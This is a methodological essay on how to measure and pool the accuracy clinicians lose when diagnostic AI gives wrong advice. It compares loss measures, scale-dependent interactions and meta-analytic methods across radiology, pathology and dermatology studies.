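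In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from baseline, and accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the standard one. These figures are close because the standard model raised accuracy by only 2.9 points. In the lung trial, correct output helped much more, and the gap in accuracy between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong would be about 72 points (93% and 22%), more than ten times the accuracy loss.

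Leroy and colleagues found an even odder gap. Their published percentages fit only one set of counts:

| Clinicians | Correct when the software was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Fully trained | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees' 69-point gap comes from four readings. The trained clinicians did better when the software was wrong, but the wrong suggestions are unlikely to have helped them. The result is better explained by chance or easier cases, since only two children's records had wrong suggestions. Other clinicians in the study read those two records without the software, so the researchers could compare accuracy with and without it on the same cases.

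Comparing the same cases with and without AI avoids these problems, but reading order may affect the results. Taib and colleagues' readers always used the AI second. In the lung trial, half of the pathologists used it first. Guo and colleagues checked the result by comparing the two groups in the first round only, before anyone had seen a case twice. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.5 times as high with AI in that analysis and 2.3 times as high in the full trial. Remembering cases therefore probably had little effect on the overall gain, though the researchers did not repeat the check for the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong.

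Tschandl and colleagues asked clinicians for a first answer before showing them the AI output. This removes the gap between readings but may make clinicians less willing to change their minds.

Jabbour and colleagues' baseline came from different vignettes and doesn't fit any of the four categories. Unlike the last two comparisons, it leaves out the benefit of correct advice, but it assumes that the vignettes were equally hard. The researchers assigned the vignettes at random, but the biased scores for heart failure and pneumonia applied only to patients who had a high body mass index or were aged 80 or over. If such patients are harder to diagnose, part of the 11.3 points is due to the patients rather than the model.

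### Test sets and everyday practice

Most of these experiments use enriched case sets, in which disease or difficult cases are much more common than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used one cancer case for every healthy woman. The lung trial used frozen sections that pathologists had found uncertain. Of these, 46% were malignant, compared with 89% of frozen sections from 271 consecutive patients at the same hospital.

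Enrichment usually raises the AI's error rate, but the lung trial may be an exception. The AI was wrong on 2 of the 99 uncertain frozen sections, whereas its sensitivity and specificity of about 94% among the consecutive patients imply errors on roughly 6%. The two figures may be based on different cutoffs. If they are comparable, AI errors could harm a larger share of readings in routine work than the trial suggests, unless pathologists catch more of the errors there because the cases are easier.

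Many other experiments have far higher error rates, up to 50% in the trial with ten-diagnosis lists. Researchers need enough wrong-AI cases to measure a loss, but clinicians who notice frequent errors may stop trusting the system. Suppose clinicians who are 80% accurate alone on wrong-AI cases abandon 20% of their correct answers in a laboratory where the AI is wrong half the time, and 60% in a clinic where it is wrong 2% of the time. The laboratory result would understate the clinic's accuracy loss on wrong-AI cases (16 points instead of 48) but overstate the number of patients harmed by wrong output (80 per 1,000 instead of about 10).

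Clinicians also perform differently in a laboratory when no AI is involved. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had originally interpreted in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had performed better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between radiologists. Reader studies may therefore measure accuracy losses from a lower unaided baseline than the same radiologists would have at work.

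The evidence for vignettes is somewhat more encouraging. Peabody and colleagues (2000) measured the quality of outpatient care with vignettes, with trained actors who posed as patients, and from medical records. Scores from the vignettes were closer to scores from the actors than scores from the records were. This suggests that vignettes capture fairly well what doctors would do once they know a patient's story. The study is weaker support for using vignettes to study AI errors, because the doctors had no advice to resist and no images to search.

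Clinicians' working conditions could make the loss larger or smaller. In an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to worsen errors from automation bias. But a clinician who wrongly accepts a high pneumonia score in a hospital would see the patient again the next morning and might change the diagnosis if the antibiotics were not working, whereas a clinician in a web survey moves straight on to the next vignette.

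## Whether any single measure makes the losses comparable

Accuracy losses in percentage points depend on answer format, scoring and case selection, so a fair comparison between studies may need a different unit. A suitable unit would give equal results for two tasks whenever clinicians responded to wrong advice the same way on both.

The invented tasks from the section on chance levels can be used to test a measure, because the behaviour behind each figure is known. Readers know 60% of the answers in every task. In the guessing model, wrong advice replaces all of their guesses and nothing else, so accuracy falls from 80% to 60% with two options and from 65.7% to 60% with seven. In the replacement model, wrong advice replaces 40% of all their answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 48% and from 65.7% to 39.4%. Within each model, a good measure should give the same number for both tasks.

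### Points, ratios and odds

The percentage-point loss is the number of correct answers lost to wrong advice per 100 cases. In the guessing model, it is 20 points with two options and 5.7 with seven. In the replacement model, it is 32 and 26.3. Using it to compare behaviour means assuming that the same influence removes the same number of points from any starting accuracy.

Relative loss expresses the same fall as a share of the correct answers that readers had to begin with:

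relative loss = (unaided accuracy − aided accuracy) / unaided accuracy.

Relative loss, the drop in accuracy divided by starting accuracy, accounts for the fact that a reader who starts at 40% has less to lose than one who starts at 80%. In the guessing model it is 25% with two options and 8.7% with seven. In the replacement model it is 40% for both, because that model assumes wrong advice removes a fixed share of correct answers, whether the reader knew them or guessed them.

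The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. A reader with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and a reader with 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, so

odds ratio = [unaided accuracy / (1 − unaided accuracy)] / [aided accuracy / (1 − aided accuracy)]

is 4/1.5, or 2.67. With seven options it is 1.28. Statisticians often use odds because they have no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The assumption here is that advice multiplies the odds by the same factor at every starting accuracy. The replacement model does not work that way, and its odds ratios are 4.33 and 2.94.

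These three measures can also give conflicting results for real studies. The table compares the British screening readers with the chest radiologists from the section on yes-or-no tasks.

| Missed cancers | Screening readers | Chest radiologists, result kept, no box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without and with AI | 71% and 39% | 97.3% and 67.0% |
| Loss in points | 32 | 30 |
| Relative loss | 45% | 31% |
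| Odds ratio | 3.8 | about 18 |

The losses in percentage points are nearly equal. The screening readers seem more easily misled when the measure is relative loss, but the chest radiologists do when it is the odds ratio. The chest radiologists' odds ratio of 18 is also very uncertain, because odds change rapidly when accuracy is near 100%. The confidence interval for their unaided miss rate ran from 0.4% to 16%, which alone would allow an odds ratio from 2.6 to more than 100.

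### Chance correction and Cohen's kappa

None of these measures takes account of the number of options. Chance-corrected accuracy does, by putting guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (A − c) / (1 − c),

where A is accuracy and c is the chance level. Exam designers reach the same result by subtracting the number of wrong answers divided by K − 1 from the number of right ones. Without AI, the correction works perfectly on the invented tasks. Accuracy of 80% with two options and 65.7% with seven both become 60%, the share of answers that readers know.

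With wrong AI output, however, correcting for chance makes the losses on the two tasks less similar. The corrected loss is 40 points with two options and 6.7 with seven, a ratio of six to one, compared with three and a half to one before correction.

The formula fails here because it is valid only if guesses are spread evenly over the options, so that the number of wrong answers indicates how many others were right by luck. In the guessing model, readers get 40 of 100 cases wrong after seeing the advice. With two options, the formula deducts 40 supposedly lucky answers from the 60 correct ones, leaving 20. With seven options, it deducts only 40/6, or 6.7, leaving 53.3. In both tasks, readers still knew 60% of the answers, and none of their correct answers were lucky, because the wrong advice had concentrated all the guesses on one wrong option.

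In the replacement model, the chance-corrected loss is 64 points with two options and 30.7 with seven. Readers choosing between two options end up with a chance-corrected score of −4, which cannot be the share of answers they knew.

Cohen's kappa, the ordinary unweighted version of the statistic used for ordered scales, has the same form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

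Kappa measures how well two raters agree beyond what their usual mix of answers would produce. If the true categories and the reader's answers are both spread evenly across K options, chance agreement is 1/K and kappa equals chance-corrected accuracy, so the loss in the guessing model is 0.40 with two options and 0.07 with seven. The loss changes with other mixes of cases. If 80 of 100 wrong-AI cases are healthy and 20 diseased, and the reader's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on each kind, kappa falls from 0.49 to 0.14, a loss of 0.35 compared with 0.40 for an even mix.

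Kappa cannot measure the loss when all the wrong-AI cases belong to one category. In the British mammography experiment, the AI missed 14 cancers, so the reference standard for all of those cases was "cancer". Without AI, readers said "cancer" 71% of the time, so their observed agreement with the standard and the agreement expected by chance were both 71%, and kappa was 0. With AI, both figures were 39% and kappa was again 0, although sensitivity had fallen by 32 points.

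### Change in d′

The signal detection measure d′ adjusts for the number of options in another way. Under Hacker and Ratcliff's formula for choices among several options, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% with two options lowers d′ by 0.83, from 1.19 to 0.36. With seven options, d′ falls by only 0.18, from 1.74 to 1.56. In the replacement model, d′ falls by 1.26 with two options and by 0.80 with seven.

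Wrong advice favours one option rather than making all the options harder to tell apart. A single d′ cannot describe that effect, so a fall in d′ is not a fair comparison across task formats. For yes-or-no tasks, d′ also requires both sensitivity and specificity, so researchers cannot calculate it from missed cancers alone.

Combining misses and false alarms into one measure, d′, does not help much. If the medians from the British experiment are treated as averages, readers without AI flagged 71% of the cancers that the AI missed and 79% of the healthy women it falsely marked. Their d′ was therefore −0.25, as if they were worse than chance. With AI it was −0.56. The values are negative because the calculation included only cases the AI got wrong, and many of those cases also misled people.

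### Following, switching and self-reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice usually count decisions instead of converting accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's. When only cases with wrong AI output are counted, this fraction is the following rate. In the guessing model it is 40% for both tasks, which makes it the first measure here that is equal across them. The two rates are equal only if readers give up every guess. If they gave up half of their guesses, the rate would be 30% with two options and 23% with seven, because the remaining guesses match the AI's answer by chance more often when there are two options. In the replacement model the rate is 52% with two options and 43% with seven.

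The switch rate excludes accidental agreement by counting only initially correct answers:

switch rate = correct first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer / all correct first answers on wrong-AI cases.

The switch rate equals relative loss in both models because the modelled readers never correct a mistake or change an answer for any other reason. Real readers do both. The endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus had a switch rate of 29%, but they also corrected 5 wrong answers, so their relative loss was 21%.

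Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a closely related measure, relative self-reliance:

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice.

Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI's answer is wrong, is meant to measure how well they resist wrong advice. On a task with two options, it equals 1 minus the switch rate. With more options it can be lower, because it also falls when someone abandons a correct answer for a wrong one that the AI did not suggest. Schemmer and colleagues pair it with relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people change when the AI's answer is right. In the guessing model, relative self-reliance is 75% with two options and 91.3% with seven, so readers of seven-option cases seem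 better at resisting wrong advice. In the replacement model, it is 60% for both.

The measure treats every correct first answer as something the person knew, which can be misleading, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 199 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing advice from an AI system that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, and the researchers concluded that these participants could tell when the advice was wrong and relied on themselves to a high degree.

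However, the hotel-review participants were right on only 55.5% of reviews before the advice, when guessing would give 50%. Under the guessing model, they knew 11% of the answers, and about four fifths of their correct first answers were lucky guesses. They also switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%). A simpler reading is that they seldom changed their minds and could hardly tell good advice from bad. The endoscopists kept 50 of 70 correct answers, a relative self-reliance of 71.4%, but it would be odd to conclude that they resisted bad advice for the same reasons as the hotel-review participants.

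*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes another measure from Cabitza and colleagues, an odds ratio that they call automation bias. If D is the number of cases in which people abandon a correct answer after wrong advice, S the number in which they keep it, and N the number of all cases with AI, then

automation bias = [D / (N − D)] × [(N − S) / S].

A value above 1 is supposed to show that the AI has a harmful influence, but the value exceeds 1 only when people abandon more correct answers than they keep. In the two-option replacement example, with 100 wrong-AI cases, D is 32 and S is 48, so the value is 0.51 even though readers lost 40% of their correct answers. Adding 100 cases where the AI is right raises the value to 0.60, although readers' behavior has not changed.

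No standard measure has emerged. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 some measure of over-reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 the agreement fraction, and many used more than one.

### A measure for each model

The table gives the results on the invented tasks.

| Measure | Guessing model, 2 options | Guessing model, 7 options | Replacement model, 2 options | Replacement model, 7 options |
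|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in points | 20 | 5.7 | 32 | 26.3 |
| Relative loss | 25% | 8.7% | 40% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 1.28 | 4.33 | 2.94 |
| Chance-corrected loss, in points | 40 | 6.7 | 64 | 30.7 |
| Fall in kappa, even mix | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Fall in d′ | 0.83 | 0.18 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| Following rate | 40% | 40% | 52% | 43% |
| Switch rate | 25% | 8.7% | 40% | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 91.3% | 60% | 60% |

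No measure gives equal results for both tasks in both models. Relative loss, the switch rate and relative self-reliance give equal results in the replacement model, where advice affects known and guessed answers alike. The rate at which readers follow the AI's advice is equal across tasks in the guessing model, but only because readers in that model give up every guess.

A measure designed for the guessing model divides the loss in points by the number of lucky correct answers per 100 unaided readings. That number is c × (100 − unaided accuracy) / (1 − c), which is 20 with two options and 5.7 with seven. The result is 100% in both tasks, correctly showing that readers gave up all their lucky guesses. In the replacement model, the same calculation gives 160% and 460%, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 100%.

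Any choice of measure involves an assumption about how readers use advice. A researcher who divides each loss by unaided accuracy before comparing a mammography study with a skin-lesion study assumes that wrong advice overturns the same share of correct answers whether readers knew them or guessed them. If that is untrue, the comparison can show a difference in behaviour where none exists or hide a real one.

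### Interactions that depend on the scale

Wrong advice lowers accuracy by more points with two options than with seven. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions of this kind appear or vanish depending on the scale of measurement.

Loftus imagined a memory experiment that tests people after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, with accuracy falling faster in one condition. Psychologists want to know how fast the quality of the information in memory declines, but accuracy reflects that quality only through an unknown curve, so a faster drop in accuracy may not mean faster forgetting. Loftus converted the same four scores using four possible curves. In the condition where accuracy fell faster, forgetting was still faster with two of the curves, equally fast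 with another, and slower with the last.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a 100-kilometre drive to show that equal changes on one scale can be unequal on another. Raising the speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but raising it from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

In the replacement model's example with wrong AI advice, the same four accuracies give a larger, equal or smaller loss with two options than with seven, depending on the measure. In percentage points, the loss is larger with two options (32) than with seven (26.3). As a share of correct answers, it is 40% for both. The loss is smaller with two options when measured by the average number of cases readers need per correct answer. That number rises by 0.83 with two options, from 1.25 to 2.08, and by 1.01 with seven, from 1.52 to 2.54.

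Loftus found that only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes or the lines on a graph at least touch, cannot be removed by such changes of scale. The guessing model is a borderline example because its lines touch without crossing. Accuracy falls to 60% in both formats, from 80% with two options and from 65.7% with seven. Any scale that preserves the order of accuracies will therefore show a larger fall with two options.

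That protection holds only if the same scale suits both formats, which is doubtful. An accuracy of 60% on a yes-or-no question may reflect much less knowledge than 60% on a choice among seven diagnoses. Chance correction and d′ therefore convert accuracy differently for each format, and once each format has its own scale, almost any pattern of losses is possible.

Diagnostic accuracy is particularly prone to this problem. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, note that interactions can appear or disappear with scaling when outcomes have only two values or scales have floors and ceilings. Both conditions apply here, since each diagnosis is either right or wrong and accuracy is bounded at 0% and 100%. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that an apparent interaction may be two separate effects that simply add up, recorded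 with a measure that is not proportional to the thing of interest.

One partial remedy is to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a memory study, did this with response times and got virtually the same results each time. In the studies of wrong AI output, the comparison between the screening readers and the chest radiologists would fail this check, because relative loss and the odds ratio rank the two groups in opposite orders.

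### What matters to patients

There is still a good argument for comparing the losses in percentage points. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that psychologists should worry about scale because they care about a hidden mental process rather than the score itself. A hospital cares about the score because it reflects how many patients are diagnosed correctly. If 1,000 patients receive wrong AI output on a task like the two-option one in the guessing model, 200 of them lose a correct diagnosis, compared with 57 on the seven-option task. It makes no difference to those patients whether the doctor gave up knowledge or a lucky guess. On this view, the yes-or-no task is more dangerous even if doctors defer to the AI equally on both.

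A study should always report the loss in percentage points, but a loss measured on one group of readers has to be converted before it applies to another. Suppose wrong AI output lowers readers' accuracy from 80% to 60% in an experiment, and a hospital wants to predict the effect on its specialists, who are right on 95% of similar cases. The specialists will lose 20 points if the loss in points stays the same, 24 if the relative loss does, and 7 if the odds ratio does. The hospital cares only about the loss in points, but to predict it, the hospital needs a model of how wrong AI output affects readers with different baseline accuracy.

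Points also weight all errors equally, and they miss changes from one wrong diagnosis to another that would affect treatment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, suggest scoring decisions by their payoff, which would let researchers count a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then separate the payoff lost by relying on the AI too often or too rarely from the payoff lost by relying on it in the wrong cases.

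Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases that fall into two recognisable groups of 50. The AI is right in 45 cases in the first group and 15 in the second. Always following the AI would give 60 correct answers, and following it only in the first group would give 80. If the doctor follows it in 40 cases in the first group and 30 in the second, but can't tell within each group when it is right, the result is also 60 correct answers on average. Following the AI equally often, but in all 50 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, would give 72. Compared with the best possible 80, the doctor therefore loses 8 correct answers by relying on the AI too often and 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases.

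This framework is better suited to judging a whole system than to comparing losses from wrong output. When the AI is wrong in every case, the best strategy is never to follow it, so combining the two sources of advice gains nothing. The measure divides the loss by that gain, which is zero, so it is undefined.

### Data that separate the models

Researchers can choose between models based on evidence if they collect data on which the models disagree. They can start by recording participants' answers before and after the advice, but the hotel-review experiment shows that these are not enough, because they don't distinguish a lucky guess from a known answer.

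Confidence ratings can help to distinguish the guessing model from the replacement model. Suppose that in 100 two-option cases where the AI is wrong, 60 first answers are correct because the reader knows them and 20 are correct by luck. In the guessing model, readers change all 20 lucky answers and none of the 60 known ones. In the replacement model, they change 8 of the 20 and 24 of the 60. If readers rate their confidence accurately, the guessing model predicts that nearly all changes will come from low-confidence answers, and the replacement model predicts the same rate of change at every confidence level. The Romanian radiology residents changed low-confidence ratings far more often than high-confidence ones, which fits the guessing model better, though their changes include those towards correct AI output.

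Self-rated confidence is often inaccurate, however. Ma and colleagues call people underconfident when they give a correct answer with low confidence, and overconfident when they give a wrong answer with high confidence. A doctor who knows the right answer but doubts it would look like a guesser in this analysis. To measure the inaccuracy, Ma and colleagues group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the average gap is 10 points. Researchers could use this measure to decide how far to trust the ratings.

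On tasks with more than two options, the option that readers choose is even more informative. With seven options, the two models make very different predictions about where the switches to the AI's wrong answer come from:

| Switches to the AI's wrong answer, per 100 wrong-AI cases | Guessing model | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| From a correct answer | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| From a different wrong answer | 28.6 | 11.4 |

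The guessing model produces five switches from a wrong answer for each switch from a correct one, whereas the replacement model produces more than twice as many switches from correct answers as from wrong ones. The usual classifications discard this information. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compares three schemes. The one that relative self-reliance is based on leaves out cases where the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. The other two class these cases as over-reliance or detrimental reliance, whether or not the person moved from one wrong answer to another. Researchers therefore need to publish the actual diagnoses, or at least the number of such moves.

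The last requirement is a set of answers from other readers who see the same cases without AI. These answers show how often people would reach the AI's wrong answer by themselves, as family doctors did in 40% of the simulated consultations where they could not see the AI's list. They also show which cases readers can answer without guessing. If 20 readers guessed on a yes-or-no question, the chance that all of them would be correct is about one in a million. So when 20 unaided readers all answer correctly, anyone who abandons that answer after wrong advice probably knew it beforehand. This method needs no confidence ratings, but it measures what a typical reader knows, not what a particular reader knows.

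The skin-lesion experiment with altered probabilities probably came closest to collecting these data, because each rater's first answers could also serve as unaided readings for the other raters. Both models are compatible with the published median loss, but comparing them with the individual answers could reveal which fits better.

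## Pooling the losses across specialties

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average. Researchers have begun to publish meta-analyses of the effects of wrong AI output, but the studies they combine differ in answer format, scoring and comparison. No measure of the loss corrects for all of these differences.

### Random-effects pooling and I²

Each study contributes an estimate, such as an accuracy loss, and a standard error, which describes how far the estimate would typically miss the true value by chance. In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, researchers assume that every study has the same true value. In a random-effects meta-analysis, they assume that the true values vary around a mean, with a standard deviation called τ (tau), and they estimate that mean. The weight of each study in the average is

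weight = 1 / (standard error² + τ²).

To judge how much the studies disagree, researchers calculate a statistic called Q. They take each study's distance from the fixed-effect average, square it, divide it by the squared standard error and add up the results. If chance were the only source of disagreement, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus 1, known as the degrees of freedom. The share of the variation that chance does not explain is

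I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q,

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose three studies measure the loss from wrong AI output, each with a standard error of 3 points. In all three, the readers follow the guessing model and know 60% of the answers.

| Study | Accuracy loss | Distance from the average | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 20 points | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Seven options | 5.7 points | 2.9 | 0.9 |
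| Free text | 0 points | 8.6 | 8.2 |

The pooled loss is 8.6 points, which doesn't match the loss on any of the three tasks. Q is 23.6 with 2 degrees of freedom, so I² is 21.6/23.6, or about 92%. Clinicians in all three studies responded to wrong advice in the same way, taking the AI's wrong answer on 40% of the cases, but a reviewer would normally take an I² this high to mean that they responded very differently. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 20 points, so the reviewer might even report no significant harm.

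The average also depends on which formats researchers happened to study. Another yes-or-no experiment with the same readers would raise it to 11.4 points.

A low I² can be just as misleading. Suppose all three studies find a loss of 20 points, so that I² is zero. Readers in a two-option task could have lost those 20 points by giving up only lucky guesses, while readers in a free-text task would have had to abandon a third of the answers they knew.

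I² is also a proportion, so it does not measure how far apart the losses are. If the three studies were smaller, with standard errors of 10 points, losses of 20, 5.7 and 0 points would give an I² of only 6%.

A random-effects model gives smaller studies relatively more weight than a fixed-effect model does, according to training slides from Cochrane (2022), an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence. If the two-option study had a standard error of 1 point instead of 3, which would take about nine times as many readings, a fixed-effect analysis would give it 82% of the weight and produce a pooled loss of 16.9 points. A random-effects analysis would give it 35% of the weight and produce a pooled loss of 8.8 points.

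*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, recommends prediction intervals for presenting the variation between studies. A prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. Three studies are far too few to predict the loss in a fourth. For the three invented studies, a common formula gives an interval of −138 to 155 points, which is wider than the range of possible losses.

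*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found that AI improved accuracy by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, with an I² of 68.6%. The confidence interval for the average was just above zero (0.003 to 0.362), but the prediction interval ran from about −0.24 to 0.60, so AI could lower accuracy in a new setting. These trials measured the overall effect of AI, not the effect of wrong output alone. The pooled average also needs caution because the four deep learning trials average 0.38, and the fifth trial, which found 0.02, had only 58 participants and should have had too little weight to pull the average down to 0.18.

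### Six diagnostic settings in one average

Before the current generation of AI, Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis estimated that wrong advice increased wrong clinical judgements by 26%, according to Rosbach and colleagues. It covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, and the estimate transfers poorly to other tasks. When they read alone, the chest radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment missed 2.7% of the cancers for which the researchers had planted AI errors. A 26% increase would take that to 3.4%, but they missed 33.0% when the AI was wrong and its result stayed on file.

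Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (*Calibrating Reliance*, AAAI 2026) pooled six of their own experiments, with 314 medical professionals in total. In each experiment, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Setting | Cases | Contrary advice accepted | Automation-bias log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 120 | 13% | −2.10 (−3.10 to −1.10) |
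| Spinal X-rays | 12 | 44% | −2.00 (−3.00 to −1.00) |
| Electrocardiograms | 20 | 32% | −1.50 (−2.60 to −0.40) |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 30 | 30% | −1.60 (−2.10 to −1.10) |
| Endoscopy, inflammation of the small bowel | 30 | 26% | −1.70 (−2.20 to −1.20) |
| Endoscopy, severity of ulcerative colitis | 30 | 27% | −1.20 (−1.70 to −0.70) |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the group's automation-bias odds ratio from the previous section, so it is negative when clinicians keep more correct answers after wrong advice than they abandon. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible because every setting scored below −1. But a group that abandons a quarter of its correct answers after wrong advice also scores below −1, and few hospitals would call that loss negligible.

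The pooled value is also uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently, as −1.83 (−2.15 to −1.51) in the text and −1.50 (−1.70 to −1.30) in the summary table. If the AI is wrong on 20% of cases and clinicians start out right on 70% of those, −1.83 corresponds to a switch rate of about 15% and −1.50 to about 20%. Neither value follows from the six settings. Pooling the table's estimates and intervals in the usual way gives about −1.57 and an I² of zero, whereas the text reports an I² of 79.3%. The pooled gain in accuracy from AI, right or wrong, is also inconsistent, at 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results section.

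For the other outcomes, I² ranged from 90% for accuracy to almost 98% for confidence. Cabitza and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to the diversity of tasks, participants and AI configurations, and argue that it makes the findings more realistic. That would be true if the six settings were a fair sample of diagnostic work, but they are the ones this group had studied. The separate results are more informative than the average. Clinicians accepted 28% of contrary advice overall, but the rate ranged from 13% to 44% across settings and was highest for spinal X-rays, where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician.

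Cabitza and colleagues coded every answer as right or wrong, including grades of colitis severity, which also hides how far off a wrong grade was. A clinician who moved from a grade one step off to the AI's grade three steps off would count as wrong both times, and the move would not affect the log-odds.

### A pooled odds ratio from radiology

A conference poster, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), covers five studies of mammography, chest radiography and MRI. Its pooled odds ratio is 4.89 (confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). The abstract reports neither I² nor a prediction interval.

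If the ratio compares readers with and without wrong AI output, a radiologist who is 80% accurate without AI would lose 35 percentage points, while one who is 97% accurate would lose only 10. For the first radiologist, the confidence interval alone allows any loss from 15 to 54 points.

However, the ratio does not always make that comparison. The poster's largest odds ratio is 15.57, for inexperienced radiologists, whose accuracy it describes as dropping from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI was incorrect. Those are Dratsch and colleagues' results, so the 79.7% is accuracy with correct AI suggestions, not without AI. If unaided accuracy was 46.6%, as it was for the Romanian residents, the odds ratio for wrong suggestions would be about 3.5.

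The mistake is easy to make because summaries of this experiment often say that accuracy fell. Sánchez, for example, writes that the proportion of correct ratings "fell" when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A reviewer who takes the two percentages from such a sentence would have no reason to suspect that both come from readings with AI.

According to the poster's abstract, automation bias is consistent across radiology subspecialties and experience levels. A pooled odds ratio above 1 cannot show that, because the average can be above 1 even when some groups lose no accuracy. In the brain aneurysm experiment, for instance, false AI findings did not change how many readings very experienced radiologists rated unremarkable.

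### Reviews that pooled less

In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), Krakowski, Kim and colleagues combined ten studies but did not estimate the loss from wrong AI output. They reported only that two studies had found clinicians did worse with incorrect recommendations. Their pooled results cover all cases. With AI, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%.

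The meta-analysis used a bivariate model, which pools sensitivity and specificity together and accounts for the trade-off between them. This suits detection better than a single accuracy figure, which can hide a change in the readers' threshold. The analysis also separated the task formats. In five studies where clinicians only judged whether a lesion was malignant, specificity barely changed, from 78.4% to 79.6%. In five where they named the most likely diagnosis, it rose from 81.4% to 88.8%. The clinicians, images and AI systems also differed between these groups, so the format may not be the cause.

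Most of the ten studies tested the same clinicians with and without AI. The software could not handle paired data, so Krakowski and colleagues modelled aided and unaided readings separately, which lost information. They also warn that the subgroups are small.

A 2021 review of 37 studies of machine-learning decision support includes no meta-analysis because the medical conditions, outcomes and metrics varied too much. The reviewers instead counted results. Of the 107 results with a test of statistical significance, 54 improved with the software, 49 showed no clear change and 4 got worse. Counting avoids a meaningless average, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The median study also had only four clinicians, and a study that small can easily miss a real effect.

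### Differences or ratios

Ratios might seem better for pooling than percentage points. Statisticians have debated this choice for trials of drugs and other treatments, where they call the difference between two percentages the risk difference.

In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002), Deeks found that across 551 systematic reviews, risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent between trials than risk differences. In a sample of 114 meta-analyses of treatments that prevent bad outcomes, patients at the highest risk gained the most in absolute terms, as one would expect if a treatment prevents a fixed share of those outcomes.

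The same data give two risk ratios, one for correct answers and one for errors, and they can predict very different results. Suppose wrong AI output lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%. The share of correct answers falls by a quarter, and the share of errors doubles. For specialists who are 95% accurate alone, the first ratio predicts 71% accuracy with wrong AI output and the second predicts 90%. For hard cases on which clinicians are 40% accurate, the errors can't double because 60% of answers are already wrong. Deeks found that these two ratios differ more in their predictions than any other pair of measures he considered, and argued that the choice should rest on evidence and clinical reasoning as well as on which measure varies least across a few trials.

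Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele question the evidence that risk differences are less consistent in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* That evidence came from reviewers counting how often a statistical test detected variation between trials, and the test may be more sensitive on one scale than another. In one of their examples, a treatment does nothing in population A, where 20.6% of patients recover either way, and raises recovery from 27% to 46% in population B. The effect differs between the populations on any scale. With 75 patients per group, the test detects this difference 47% of the time using risk differences but only 35% using odds ratios. They add that other examples favour the odds ratio, and conclude that reviewers should not routinely avoid any of the measures.

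Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agree about the sensitivity of the tests but argue that there are also theoretical reasons to expect odds ratios to vary less. For example, an odds ratio can take any value at any starting point, whereas a reader who starts at 40% accuracy cannot lose 50 percentage points. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that such arguments show only that a measure is free to vary independently of the starting point, not that it stays the same across studies.

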